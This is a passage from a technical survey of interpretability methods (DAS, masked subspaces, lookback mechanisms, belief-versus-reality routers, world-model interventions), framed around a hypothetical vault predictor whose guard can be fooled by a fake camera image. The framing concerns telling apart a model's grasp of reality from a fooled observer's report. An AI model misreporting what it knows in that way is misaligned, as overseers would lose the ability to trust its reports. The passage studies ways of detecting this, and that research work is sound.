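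Testing a probe on new prompts can give a very different result from testing it on new cities. A linear probe for a city's latitude was right almost every time on new prompts about cities it was trained on, but only 18% of the time on new cities, so it had mostly memorised the cities. In the vault, the equivalent of holding out cities is to hold out whole kinds of deception, since a subspace that works on new footage of the same fake image may represent only that image.

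Even a subspace that passes may contain something more basic than the variable the researcher had in mind. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found. In the matching task, they took the subspace for "the left pair matches" and searched it for the identity of the first object. Swapping the best candidate did no better than chance. In BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs, DAS found a subspace that perfectly controlled whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this subspace split almost perfectly (an IIA of about 0.97) into one part for each word's identity, and later layers could work out the relation from those identities.

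A subspace that controls the forecast of the guard's words might hold V, what the camera shows, or it might hold D and T as separate variables that later layers combine.

### Choosing from a fixed list of directions

The k directions in DAS can point anywhere, so learning them requires fitting roughly n × k numbers. A learned mask requires fitting only n, because it selects from directions that the researcher has already fixed. One natural choice is the singular vectors of the activations. To find them, the researcher stacks activations from many runs as the rows of a matrix A, after subtracting their average, and computes its singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ. (This V is a matrix, unrelated to the camera variable.) The columns of V are the singular vectors, or principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

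Each singular vector then gets a mask value between 0 and 1, mᵢ = σ(aᵢ/c), where aᵢ is a learned number and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range. With the mask values on the diagonal of a matrix M, the swap is

h′ = h_b + VMVᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The loss is the DAS loss plus a penalty that keeps the selection small. During training, c shrinks towards zero, which pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. If the finished mask has k ones, the swap is the same kind as in DAS, with the k selected columns forming P.

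A mask has fewer numbers to fit, so it is less likely to overfit, but it can't isolate a variable that lies between the listed directions. Using singular vectors as the list is also risky when the variable tracks a rare event. Suppose the diamond is missing in half of all runs, a fake image appears in 1%, and the two directions have equal length. The variance of the activations is then about 25 times as large along the diamond's direction as along the fake image's, and a little noise could mix the fake image's direction with others of similarly low variance.

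The benchmark *MIB* compared masks over principal components, sparse autoencoder features and single neurons. The masks over components and features generally did no better than the masks over neurons, so single neurons are a better unit than the matching task might suggest. DAS, which uses directions that cut across neurons, still beat all three on most tests.

### Moving one prediction and leaving the other alone

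The loss above depends only on how a swap changes one output. Swapping a subspace trained to change the country of Paris may also change its language without raising the loss. RAVEL detects this with two scores: Cause counts the swaps that change the intended answer, and Iso counts those that leave answers about other attributes unchanged.

Multi-task DAS trains on both. If L_A is the DAS loss for changing an attribute A to the source's value, and L_j is the loss for keeping another attribute j at the base's value, then with m other attributes it minimises

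L = L_A + (1/m) × (L₁ + … + L_m).

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023. These are the percentages for cities that the methods had not seen in training:

| Subspace for | Method | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| country | multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| average of six attributes | DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| average of six attributes | multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 |

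With the second loss, multi-task DAS leaves other attributes unchanged far more often, but it also fails more often to change the one it should. The average of the two scores can hide this failure, because a swap that does nothing gets about 100 on Iso and 0 on Cause, for an average of 50. On new prompts, the multi-task subspace for language scored 90.3 on Iso and only 20.0 on Cause, so it preserved the other attributes largely by changing very little.

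The methods separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. The model may compute a city's language partly from its country. If so, changing the country should also change the language, and a perfect isolation score is the wrong goal.

The same goes for the diamond and the guard's report, so the loss should take both targets from the causal model. If S* and R* are the values that the model gives for the scale and the report after the swap, the loss is

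L = average over pairs of [−log p(S* | b, h′) − log p(R* | b, h′)].

For V, this amounts to RAVEL's objective, but for D, the target for the report depends on whether the base run has a fake image.

Training only on clear-camera runs can pick out the wrong variable, as the two-neuron network shows. Suppose the swap must change the scale but not the report. Copying neuron 1 from the source to the base does this perfectly. If the base has the diamond, h_b = (0.8, 0.6), and the source does not, the patched activation is (0, 0.6). Its scale score is 0.36 and its report score is 0.84, so the predicted weight vanishes while the guard still says "It's there". The reverse swap works too. But neuron 1 is not the diamond variable. The patched activation is a mixture of 0.36 of a diamond and 0.48 of a fake image, and when the base run has a real fake image, the same swap can have no effect, as the earlier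 table shows. Training on both kinds of base run, with the right targets for each, rules out this solution.

### How well attributes separate now

*MIB* repeats the RAVEL test on newer models, using the country, continent and language of cities. The answer should change in half of the test pairs and stay the same in the other half, so doing nothing again scores about 50. The table gives the best result from any layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. Its last row comes from a competition based on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

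| What the swap copies | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| masked autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| masked principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| masked neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Whole-state patching is barely better than doing nothing. Standard DAS does modestly better, getting a country right in 64% of tests. The non-linear step adds 15 points, but Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

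No method does well on every variable. For two-digit addition, the natural hypothesis is that the model has a variable for whether to carry a one. DAS reached 65% on this variable in Llama-3.1, as did the competition entry that attempted it. The model may add in some other way or store the carry in a form that a flat subspace cannot capture.

Newer methods have not clearly replaced DAS. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) sorts activations by their local geometry and then learns a mask over the resulting features. It consistently beat the other methods that find features without labels and was often competitive with supervised ones. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis reported that their method scored below DAS on all three attributes in both models they tested, though it beat nearly all other published methods. DAS has an advantage in such comparisons because it trains directly on the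 effect that the test measures. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that this training can inflate the measured effect of a subspace.

### Training on one prediction and testing on the other

Multi-task training builds the desired separation into the search. A cross-output transfer test checks whether separation appears without being trained for. The researcher trains a subspace only to change the physical prediction, then applies it unchanged and measures how often it changes the report. To test the other direction, the researcher trains a second subspace on the report and measures how often it changes the physical prediction.

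Raw percentages are misleading here, because even a random subspace can change some answers. The transfer score corrects for this:

transfer = (cross − random) / (own − random),

where "own" is how often the subspace changes the prediction it was trained on, "cross" is how often it changes the other one, and "random" is the rate for a random subspace of the same size. A score of 0 means that the subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means that it controls the other prediction as fully as its own. If the three rates are 100%, 83% and 33%, the transfer is 0.50/0.67, or about 0.75.

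In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han measured similar rates in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained a subspace to control an object's colour in one kind of context, such as "if things were different", and applied it to others, such as "yesterday". Transfer averaged 0.73, just above the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance for a shared mechanism.

High transfer suggests that both predictions use the same variable, provided the subspace is too small to carry everything at once. In the vault, the base runs also need a fake image, because if the camera were clear, D would transfer to the report as fully as the merged variable M.

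Low transfer suggests that the predictions depend on separate parts of the activation, but those parts may still carry the same information. In another experiment by Steele and colleagues, the prompt gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The reported colour and the recipient therefore both depended on the object's colour. A subspace trained on the reported colour changed it every time and never changed the recipient. One trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. In a second model, the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Similarly, a predictor could keep one copy of D for the scale and another for the guard's words, and low transfer would not show whose view either copy represents.

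Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared beliefs that the text states outright with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. In one model, the subspace for stated beliefs had a transfer of 0.47 to inferred ones, while the reverse figure was 0.89. They suggest that the two share a core and that inferred beliefs involve something extra. (Between belief and reality, transfer was high at one position in the text and low at another.)

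The vault's causal model predicts one-way transfer on clear-camera runs, because changing D changes the guard's view but changing V leaves the diamond where it is. However, the researcher has to look in a layer where V already exists. In an earlier layer that holds only D and T, a subspace that fully controls the report has to include information about the diamond, so changing that subspace may well move the scale too.

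## Do language models keep reality and a character's belief in separate variables?

The vault's predictor is imaginary, but language models face a simpler version of its problem whenever a character in a story is wrong about something. A capable model can usually answer both what the character thinks and what is true, so it must distinguish the two somehow. The most detailed experiments so far suggest that the model stores belief and fact in the same format, rather than in separate subspaces, and separates them when it selects which one to read.

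### Early attempts to read and change beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for variables representing reality and a character's belief in Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story came with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and two labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether Noor would believe it. The two labels differ when Noor misses the swap, and these versions are called divergence cases.

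The team trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

They then pushed the heads' activations along the probes' directions and asked the model what the character believes. Pushing towards "the character believes this" did not help with false beliefs (33% correct before, 30% after). Pushing towards "the character believes this and it is false", a direction from a joint probe, raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories that the model got right in both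 versions barely changed (37% to 38%). The push may just have made that model give the outdated answer more often.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. The probes could read the true state from the first layers, but the character's view only from the middle layers, with an accuracy of about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. The true state may be readable earlier because its label is easy to get from the wording, rather than because models work out the facts first and people's views of them later. The probes reached 95% on the true state even in a model with only 70 million parameters. In Noor's story, the swap happens in both versions, so the true statement is always the one about almond milk, while Noor's view also depends on a sentence about what Noor saw.

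Putting ten random tokens in front of the statement generally made the probes for the character's view less accurate, while the probes for the true state stayed accurate. Bortoletto and colleagues still improved the models' answers by adding a fixed vector to the activations. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised accuracy from 56% to 94% on false beliefs and from 84% to 97% on true beliefs. Since accuracy rose on both, the vector may carry something more general than whose view is at issue.

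Both studies found information about belief and showed that interventions can change answers about belief. They tested the interventions only with questions about what characters believe or would do, not about what the pitcher really contains. In terms of the vault example, they measured the report prediction but not the physical prediction.

### How a model looks back for an answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model gets from a story to an answer about belief. In each story of their dataset, CausalToM, two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers instruct the model to answer "unknown" if a character could not know what is inside. Some versions add sentences about who can see whom. The dataset has 103 names, 21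 containers and 23 contents, and each can be changed separately, which was not possible with older collections of stories. Every experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. The main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gets 95% of the questions right without the sentences about seeing and 92% with them.

The mechanism they found relies on how attention works. For the token at position t, an attention head computes a query vector q = W_Q h_t from the activation h_t. For each token s up to that point, it computes a key vector k = W_K h_s. It then takes information from each of those tokens in proportion to

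exp(q·k / √d),

where d is the length of the two vectors. The information it takes comes from a separate function of h_s. One part of an activation can therefore determine whether a head reads a token, while another part supplies the content.

Prakash and colleagues call their mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "first character". One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer's query matches the address's key, an attention head brings the payload forward. This design makes sense for a model that processes a story before the question, because it can label the story's contents and later fetch only what the question requires.

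The references are ordering IDs, which mark whether something came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. To answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model takes these steps:

1. At the token "coffee", it stores the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, with the coffee's own ordering ID as the payload.
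2. At the end of the prompt, it assembles a pointer from the character and container in the question: second character, second container.
3. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model fetches the payload, "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" then serves as a new pointer, which matches the same ordering ID at the token "coffee" and fetches the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

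If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second container". This matches neither drink, and the right answer is "unknown". So the model doesn't need a variable for what Bob thinks is in the cup. In this scheme, it stores each drink under an address that includes the believer.

### A swap that gives neither story's answer

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the final token of the prompt from one story into another. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. A pair of this kind looks like this:

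| Run | First sentence | Second sentence | Carla believes the cup contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, coffee | coffee |
| source | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, bottle, water | tea |

When they copied the activation from a layer after the 56th, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs, so by then the final token holds the drink itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is not the answer to either story. Their causal model predicts this because at that depth the token holds only "first drink", and the first drink in the base story is beer.

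This is strong evidence for a pointer. However, beer is the only other drink in the base story, so a swap that merely suppressed "coffee" might have the same effect. The team later repeated the experiments in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters and three drinks and found the same mechanism, which makes that explanation less likely.

Another experiment tested the address. The source was the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. The team replaced the activation at "beer" with the source's activation at "beer", and did the same for "coffee". The words were identical, so the swap could change the answer only through information about order. As predicted, the answer changed from one drink to the other, most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

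One prediction was that copying the ordering IDs at the names and containers would not change the answer, because the address and the pointer would both change, still match, and lead to the same drink. The answer should change only if researchers also hold the drinks' activations fixed, so that the address stays as it was. Prakash and colleagues found this in layers 20 to 34.

### Adding who can see whom

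If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The model assigns the sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla its own reference, called a visibility ID, and later tokens use a copy of this ID to fetch information about Carla.

The test used a story in which one character could not see the other, with activations copied in from a version in which the character could. A successful swap should change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying only the activations for the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither swap worked alone, but copying both sets together did. A lookback explains this result because replacing one set in those layers changes the address or the pointer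 but not both, so they no longer match.

The table puts the results in order of depth. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers.

| Tokens | Layers | What the swaps suggest they hold |
|---|---|---|
| sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 | the visibility ID |
| names and containers in the story | 20–34 | their ordering IDs |
| question and answer | after 31 | what the observed character's knowledge adds |
| drinks in the story | 33–38 | the address, and the drink's ordering ID |
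| end of the prompt | 34–52 | which drink to fetch |
| end of the prompt | after 56 | the drink itself |

The content of the visibility payload is the least certain part. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention between sentences to see what the payload depends on. They suspect it is the observed character's ordering ID, but say that stories with two characters cannot settle this.

They found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They also found partial evidence for it at similar depths in Llama-3-70B on stories like Noor's, but the pointer was in quite different subspaces there than in CausalToM. A subspace learned on one set of stories may therefore fail on another even if the model solves both in the same way.

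Eighty successes in 80 pairs is convincing for stories of this form, since the true success rate is very likely above 96%. But CausalToM provides little evidence about how a model separates belief from fact. Its questions are only about what characters believe, and nobody in its stories tampers with a container after someone has filled it, so any belief a character has is correct. The model has to tell whether a character knows what a container holds, and it could do so with a single record of each container's contents.

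### Two colours for one cup

In July 2026, Steele and colleagues published experiments that test a language model on both belief and reality in the same text. Their main example is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is", which corresponds to the report prediction, or "In fact the cup is", which corresponds to the physical prediction.

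A model could get some of these right without tracking anything, for instance by repeating the last colour it read, so Steele and colleagues put the two sentences in random order. The untuned models they studied tended to repeat the last colour, so the prompts included a few solved examples, worded differently from the test items so that a copying rule would not work on them. With these examples, the models gave the believed colour 82% to 100% of the time and the other of the two colours at most 3% of the time.

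A belief is asserted if the text states it, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", and derived if the model has to work it out from what a character saw. In the derived-belief stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When they added a sentence about what the character saw to an asserted belief, Qwen's answer never changed, and Mistral-7B's stayed the same 95% of the time. The models therefore use descriptions of what a character saw to work out derived beliefs, but those descriptions have little effect on their answers about asserted ones.

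The two kinds of belief nevertheless have partly overlapping representations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found one subspace that controls answers about asserted beliefs and another for derived beliefs. In models without instruction tuning, transfer from one kind to the other was 0.74 to 0.97. The two subspaces have eight dimensions each and overlap along about three, where the cosine of the angle between them is 0.53 to 0.59 (1 would mean an identical direction). For two random subspaces of that size, the cosine would typically stay below 0.1.

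### The value slot

The same test can compare belief with reality. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace at the colour word that the answer depends on, so that swapping it changed the model's answers about Anna's belief. They then tested the same subspace on questions about reality, and also trained on reality and tested on belief. Transfer was 0.87 to 0.95 in the three main models, against 0.03 for a random subspace. It should have been low if the models kept beliefs and facts in separate subspaces. Transfer stayed high (0.80 to 0.97) at five different depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and it was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B when the team replaced colours with materials.

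They call this subspace a value slot. It holds a value but does not determine whose value it is. The slot is better understood as a format that the model uses for both colours than as a space with room for only one, because the model has both blue and red available and gives each in answer to the right question. By contrast, the merged variable M in the vault has only a single value.

The activation at the colour word also indicates whether the colour came from a belief sentence or a reality sentence. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe distinguished the two with 100% balanced accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was close to chance.

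The part of the model that separates belief from reality acts at a different token from the colour word, so a researcher who tested only the colour word could miss it and be misled in either direction. A probe at that word distinguishes belief from reality perfectly, which might suggest that the model stores two kinds of variable. Swaps at the same word show almost no distinction, and from those the researcher might conclude that the model does not separate the two.

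### The router

That token is the last one in the question, just before the model names a colour. Steele and colleagues learned a subspace there, which they call a router, that selects whether the model reads out the belief or the reality.

A swap meant to test a router could change the answer just by copying a colour from the source run. The team ruled this out by using a source about a different object in a third colour. Suppose the base text says that Anna believes a red cup is blue, and ends with the neutral "The cup is", which models usually complete with the true colour, red. The source says that someone believes a bowl is green. If the swap copies a colour, the answer should become green. If it selects Anna's belief, the answer should become blue, which the source never mentions.

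The answer changed to the believed colour in 100% of cases and never to the source's colour. In the opposite direction, a router trained on reality changed answers about belief to the true colour, also in 100% of cases. Leakage is a router's effect on the wrong kind of question, divided by the right router's effect on that same kind of question.

| Model | Transfer of the value slot between belief and reality | Success of each router | Largest leakage |
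|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 100% | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 100% | 0.01 |

Leakage was 0.20 in an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and the reported maximum for the additional Qwen runs was 0.28. Both are below 0.30, the limit Steele and colleagues set for calling the routers separate. They set that limit before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, so those two models are the fairest test, and both passed easily.

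The low leakage suggests that belief and reality have separate selectors rather than sharing one that switches between them. The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.19 to 0.28, but this adds little by itself because unrelated subspaces are nearly perpendicular too in activations with so many dimensions.

A simple causal model of the result is

answer = the believed colour if the router selects belief, or the real colour if it selects reality.

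Swapping the value slot changes a colour, and swapping the router changes which colour the model reads.

### Removing the router from an ordinary run

A successful swap does not prove that a model normally uses the subspace. DAS searches for directions that produce a chosen effect, and it may find some that work only when a researcher writes unusual values into them. Steele and colleagues therefore did a test without a source run. They let the model process a text as usual and removed only the part of the activation in the router's subspace.

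In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to 0% on belief questions and from 77% to 2% on reality questions. The models mostly switched to the other colour. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect. So the models do depend on these directions in ordinary runs, although the evidence is weaker for Qwen, which made many mistakes even with both routers intact.

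The router subspace trained on sentences with "believes" also worked on sentences with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it responds to more than one verb.

The router resembles the pointer in a lookback, since both sit near the end of the prompt and determine what the model retrieves. If they are the same, something at each colour word must serve as the address, and the distinction the probe reads there is an obvious candidate. That information would then matter a great deal, even though swapping the value slot does not affect it. Steele and colleagues think the router may be close to the pointer, but they have not tested whether it works by matching queries and keys.

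### Is the router about belief at all?

A subspace that reliably switches a model to Anna's view may not be a variable for what Anna thinks, even though it looks like one. Steele and colleagues give a reason for doubt in their companion paper, which places the same object in several contexts. The cup may be blue in reality and green in a painting, in a film, yesterday, in someone's belief or "if things were different".

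As described earlier, a subspace trained on one context largely controlled answers about the others in Qwen2.5-3B. The same held in two small models from unrelated families, with an average transfer of 0.71 in Falcon3-3B and 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B. A subspace trained on the past controlled answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with about 30% for a random subspace. The main exception was subspaces trained on paintings, which transferred less well.

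Belief had no special position among the contexts, and was no more separate from hypothetical contexts than from the others. The router might therefore represent something like "use the value from the context that the question names, not the actual one". A researcher who had tested only belief and reality would have seen the router control one and not the other, and could easily have called it a belief variable. Steele and colleagues avoided that mistake by testing the router on contexts that don't involve anyone's beliefs.

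When one context is nested inside another, the model seems to reuse the value slot but with a new router. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the value slot transferred between past and present belief at 0.90, but the routers did not transfer at all. The same pattern held for a photograph of a painting and for a painting inside a belief. In a smaller experiment on what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a subspace for ordinary beliefs also controlled nested beliefs, with 0.90 of its effect on ordinary ones, and the nested beliefs again had their own router. This matters for the vault because a manager might have a view about what the guard believes.

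These findings are hard to reconcile, because one router works for yesterday, fiction and belief, yet past and present belief need two. The way DAS learns each router may partly explain this. When a text contains two competing contexts, training favours directions that tell them apart and may discard what they share. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the router for a past belief is built from parts for "past" and "belief".

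The models also often confused what someone might believe with what the person does believe. When a text said that someone "might believe" the cup is blue and also stated the person's actual belief, models often gave the actual belief when asked about either one. A swap could not have revealed a separate variable for the possible belief in this case, because the models did not reliably answer questions about it.

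### How clean is the separation outside the templates?

The texts in these experiments are short and uniform. Steele and colleagues used three basic templates with a few colours, simple objects and common names, which they describe as a limitation. Their experiments on belief and reality used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, because models of about 3 billion could not reliably separate a belief from a conflicting reality. The companion paper used models of about 3 billion parameters to test whether a router transfers between contexts. Larger models such as GPT-4o made no mistakes on the easier stories about who saw which painter, but outsiders cannot intervene on their activations.

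One of the team's controls failed. Copying a belief router into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral, it preserved 67% of answers, which is too close to the 63% for a random subspace to be informative. The team traces the problem to source texts that give the router slightly unnatural values for such a question. That is plausible, but it means the swap does more than switch the router to "belief". The ablation results do not have this problem, because they involve no source text.

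Behaviour in other stories suggests a less clean separation. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked OLMo-2-13B about a character who always knows where an object really is. The answers should not have depended on what anyone else knew, but they consistently shifted with another character's knowledge and with verbs such as "thinks", which do not imply that a claim is true. OLMo-2-13B is a larger version of OLMo-2-7B, in which the routers separated almost perfectly. Either the router works less well in these stories, or the model mixes the two characters' knowledge before the router selects anything.

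*Mechanist* (2026) reports similar confusion when a belief conflicts with what a model learned in training. If the prompt says James believes a final is in Los Angeles, a model may give Los Angeles as the real location. It may also make the opposite error and answer a question about James's belief with New Jersey, the location it learned in training. In Pythia-1B, some attention heads matter specifically for beliefs that a text attributes to someone. Masking these heads increasingly harmed the model's answers about such beliefs as training went on. This supports some separation of mechanisms, but masking is a cruder test than a swap because it removes everything a head does.

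### Characters in a text are not observers of a scene

In all of the colour experiments, the text gives both answers, or at least says who painted what and who saw it. The model can complete "In fact the cup is" by looking up the colour in the sentence that begins "In reality". The subspace that selects this answer might equally represent reality or what the narrator says, because the narrator is always right in these texts. In the same way, the guard's opinion always matches the diamond's presence when the camera is clear.

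The vault's predictor has no narrator, so it has to infer from footage and actions whether the diamond is there, and also what the guard will conclude from the same footage. A similar test in text could use an unreliable narrator who says the cup is red while other details imply it is blue. If the reality router then selected red, it would be following the narrator.

James's example is a little closer to the vault, because the true location comes from the model's memory and not from the prompt, but the model still learned it from things people wrote. A stronger test of whether a variable stands for the cup itself would use a prediction that depends on the cup's real colour and that the text doesn't state.

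## Which variables control a model's predictions of consequences?

If a variable represents the cup's real colour, changing it should change the model's predictions about what will happen to the cup, including things the prompt doesn't mention. The clearest tests use models that infer the state of a small world and predict what happens next.

The classic example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* by Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023). This transformer was trained to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe read a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model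 was not simply recalling similar games.

Later studies applied the same idea to physics. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) summarises three of them. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph and colleagues found that a video model can spread the direction of an object's motion over many units rather than keeping it in one coordinate. Zhang (2026) found roughly linear representations of game states in two simulators trained for reinforcement learning, and changed the simulators' predictions by shifting activations along a probe's directions. Alam (2026) used a similar direction to change a video model's judgements of whether a scene was physically plausible. Liu and Chen point out that such results show that physical information can steer an output, but not that an altered fact will persist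 in the model's later predictions without further intervention.

### Changing a ball's velocity inside the model

Liu and Chen tested this in a world model, a network that keeps an internal state and uses it to predict how a scene will develop. In their scene, two balls bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. The model stores its state as a list h of 192 numbers and updates it at each time step. It receives the balls' positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers. After step 7 it receives no more observations and predicts the next 12 steps from its state alone.

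Suppose a researcher wants the model to continue as if one ball were moving faster at step 7. Feeding it an edited observation would produce an ordinary internal state for the faster ball. Liu and Chen did this for many training examples and recorded how each state differed from the one in the unedited run. The singular vectors of those differences gave them a few directions, the columns of a matrix P. They also fitted a linear formula that takes the balls' positions and velocities and the requested edit, and gives the amount c to add along each direction. For a new example, they changed the state once,

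h′ = h + Pc,

and let the model run.

This has the same form as a swap in DAS, but the new value comes from the formula instead of from a source run. Liu and Chen also fitted P and the formula to internal states instead of to the desired outputs, and used the predictions only to choose settings such as the number of directions.

One or two directions were too few, and four was the smallest number that passed. In three newly trained models, the single change produced the right 12-step future, meeting all of the team's criteria at once, in 71% to 100% of cases. Two models passed the 80% threshold both when the balls never touched and when the edit changed a later collision. The third fell short only when the balls never touched. A random change of the same size failed in all three models. The directions came from edits to one component of a ball's velocity, but they also worked for edits to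 both components at once about 90% of the time.

Edits to a ball's position show why controls matter. When Liu and Chen changed a position by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the altered models' predictions passed the accuracy test every time, but so did those of unaltered models and models with a random change. The shifts were smaller than a ball's radius (0.25), so they may have altered the future too little for the test to detect. The result is therefore not evidence for or against a position variable.

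### Where the change goes afterwards

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the change through the next 12 steps by subtracting the unaltered run's state from the altered run's. After one step, only 1% to 14% of the difference's squared length remained in the four original directions. A random difference would have about 2% (4/192) there.

The change had moved, but it had not dissolved into the rest of the state. To track it, Chen and Liu used the Jacobian J at each step of the unaltered run, which is the matrix of rates at which each number in the next state responds to each number in the current one. Multiplying by these matrices carries the original directions forward by k steps:

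P_k = J_{k−1} ⋯ J₁ J₀ P.

The four moving directions captured 87% to 97% of the difference after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve.

They also restarted the model at later steps from the state that this calculation predicted. On a scale where 0 is no better than the unaltered run and 1 is as good as the original change, the restarts typically scored between 0.74 and 1.03 across nine models. An LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, behaved similarly but needed six directions. This suggests that the first model's four directions are not simply the four velocity components of two balls, and Liu and Chen warn against reading them as named physical variables.

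The linear calculation is less accurate at forecasting how the whole change affects the predicted positions and velocities. Its typical error was 19% to 116% of the actual effect, depending on the model and the kind of case. An error above 100% is worse than forecasting no effect. The errors were larger when the edit changed a collision.

When testing a candidate variable in such a model, the time step therefore matters as much as the subspace. The directions from step 7 also worked when Liu and Chen made the change at any step from 5 to 9, each time just after the model had received an observation. But once the model runs without observations, the altered velocity moves to new directions at every step. A researcher who kept swapping the original four directions could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model no longer represented the velocity.

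### Taking an object away

Deleting something is a cruder way to find out what a prediction depends on. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (BAIZ Team, 2026) does this with V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts future frames as internal features rather than pixels. The team added a module that sorts the features into eight slots, each meant for one object, and trained a small readout to answer questions about what will happen. On the benchmark Physion++, the question is whether two objects will touch. The table gives the results for 800 videos, and the right answer was "yes" for 379 of them.

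| What the readout receives | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| video features and all slots | 71.75% | 401 |
| the same, without the target object | 63.25% | 565 |
| the same, without an irrelevant object | 70.88% | 378 |
| video features only | 66.13% | 366 |

Removing the target object lowered performance by 8.5 points, while removing an irrelevant one lowered it by less than one, so the answers do depend on the right object. But without the target's slot, the readout did worse than a readout with no slots at all, and it answered "yes" far more often. The empty slot seems to have biased the answers towards "yes" as well as removing information. The loss is smaller on a measure that ignores this bias. The probability that the readout scores a random "yes" video above a random "no" video fell from 0.80 to 0.74 without the target, and to 0.78 without the irrelevant object.

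The contrast was weaker on CLEVRER, a set of questions about colliding shapes. Removing the relevant object lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 43.5%, and removing an irrelevant one lowered it to 47.3%, so about two fifths of the first drop came from removing any object, relevant or not.

In both experiments, V-JEPA 2 has already made its forecast by the time the readout uses the slots. The results show which objects the answers depend on, but they don't identify the variables that produce the forecast. The equivalent in the vault would be changing the reporter's input without changing the predictor.

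### Stating a fact and drawing a conclusion from it

A consequence can also be something a language model has to infer. In the sorting task of Steele and colleagues, swaps in the subspace that controlled the colour Qwen2.5-3B reported never changed who received the object. After such a swap, the model might call a blue cup red and still give it to Anna, who gets the blue things.

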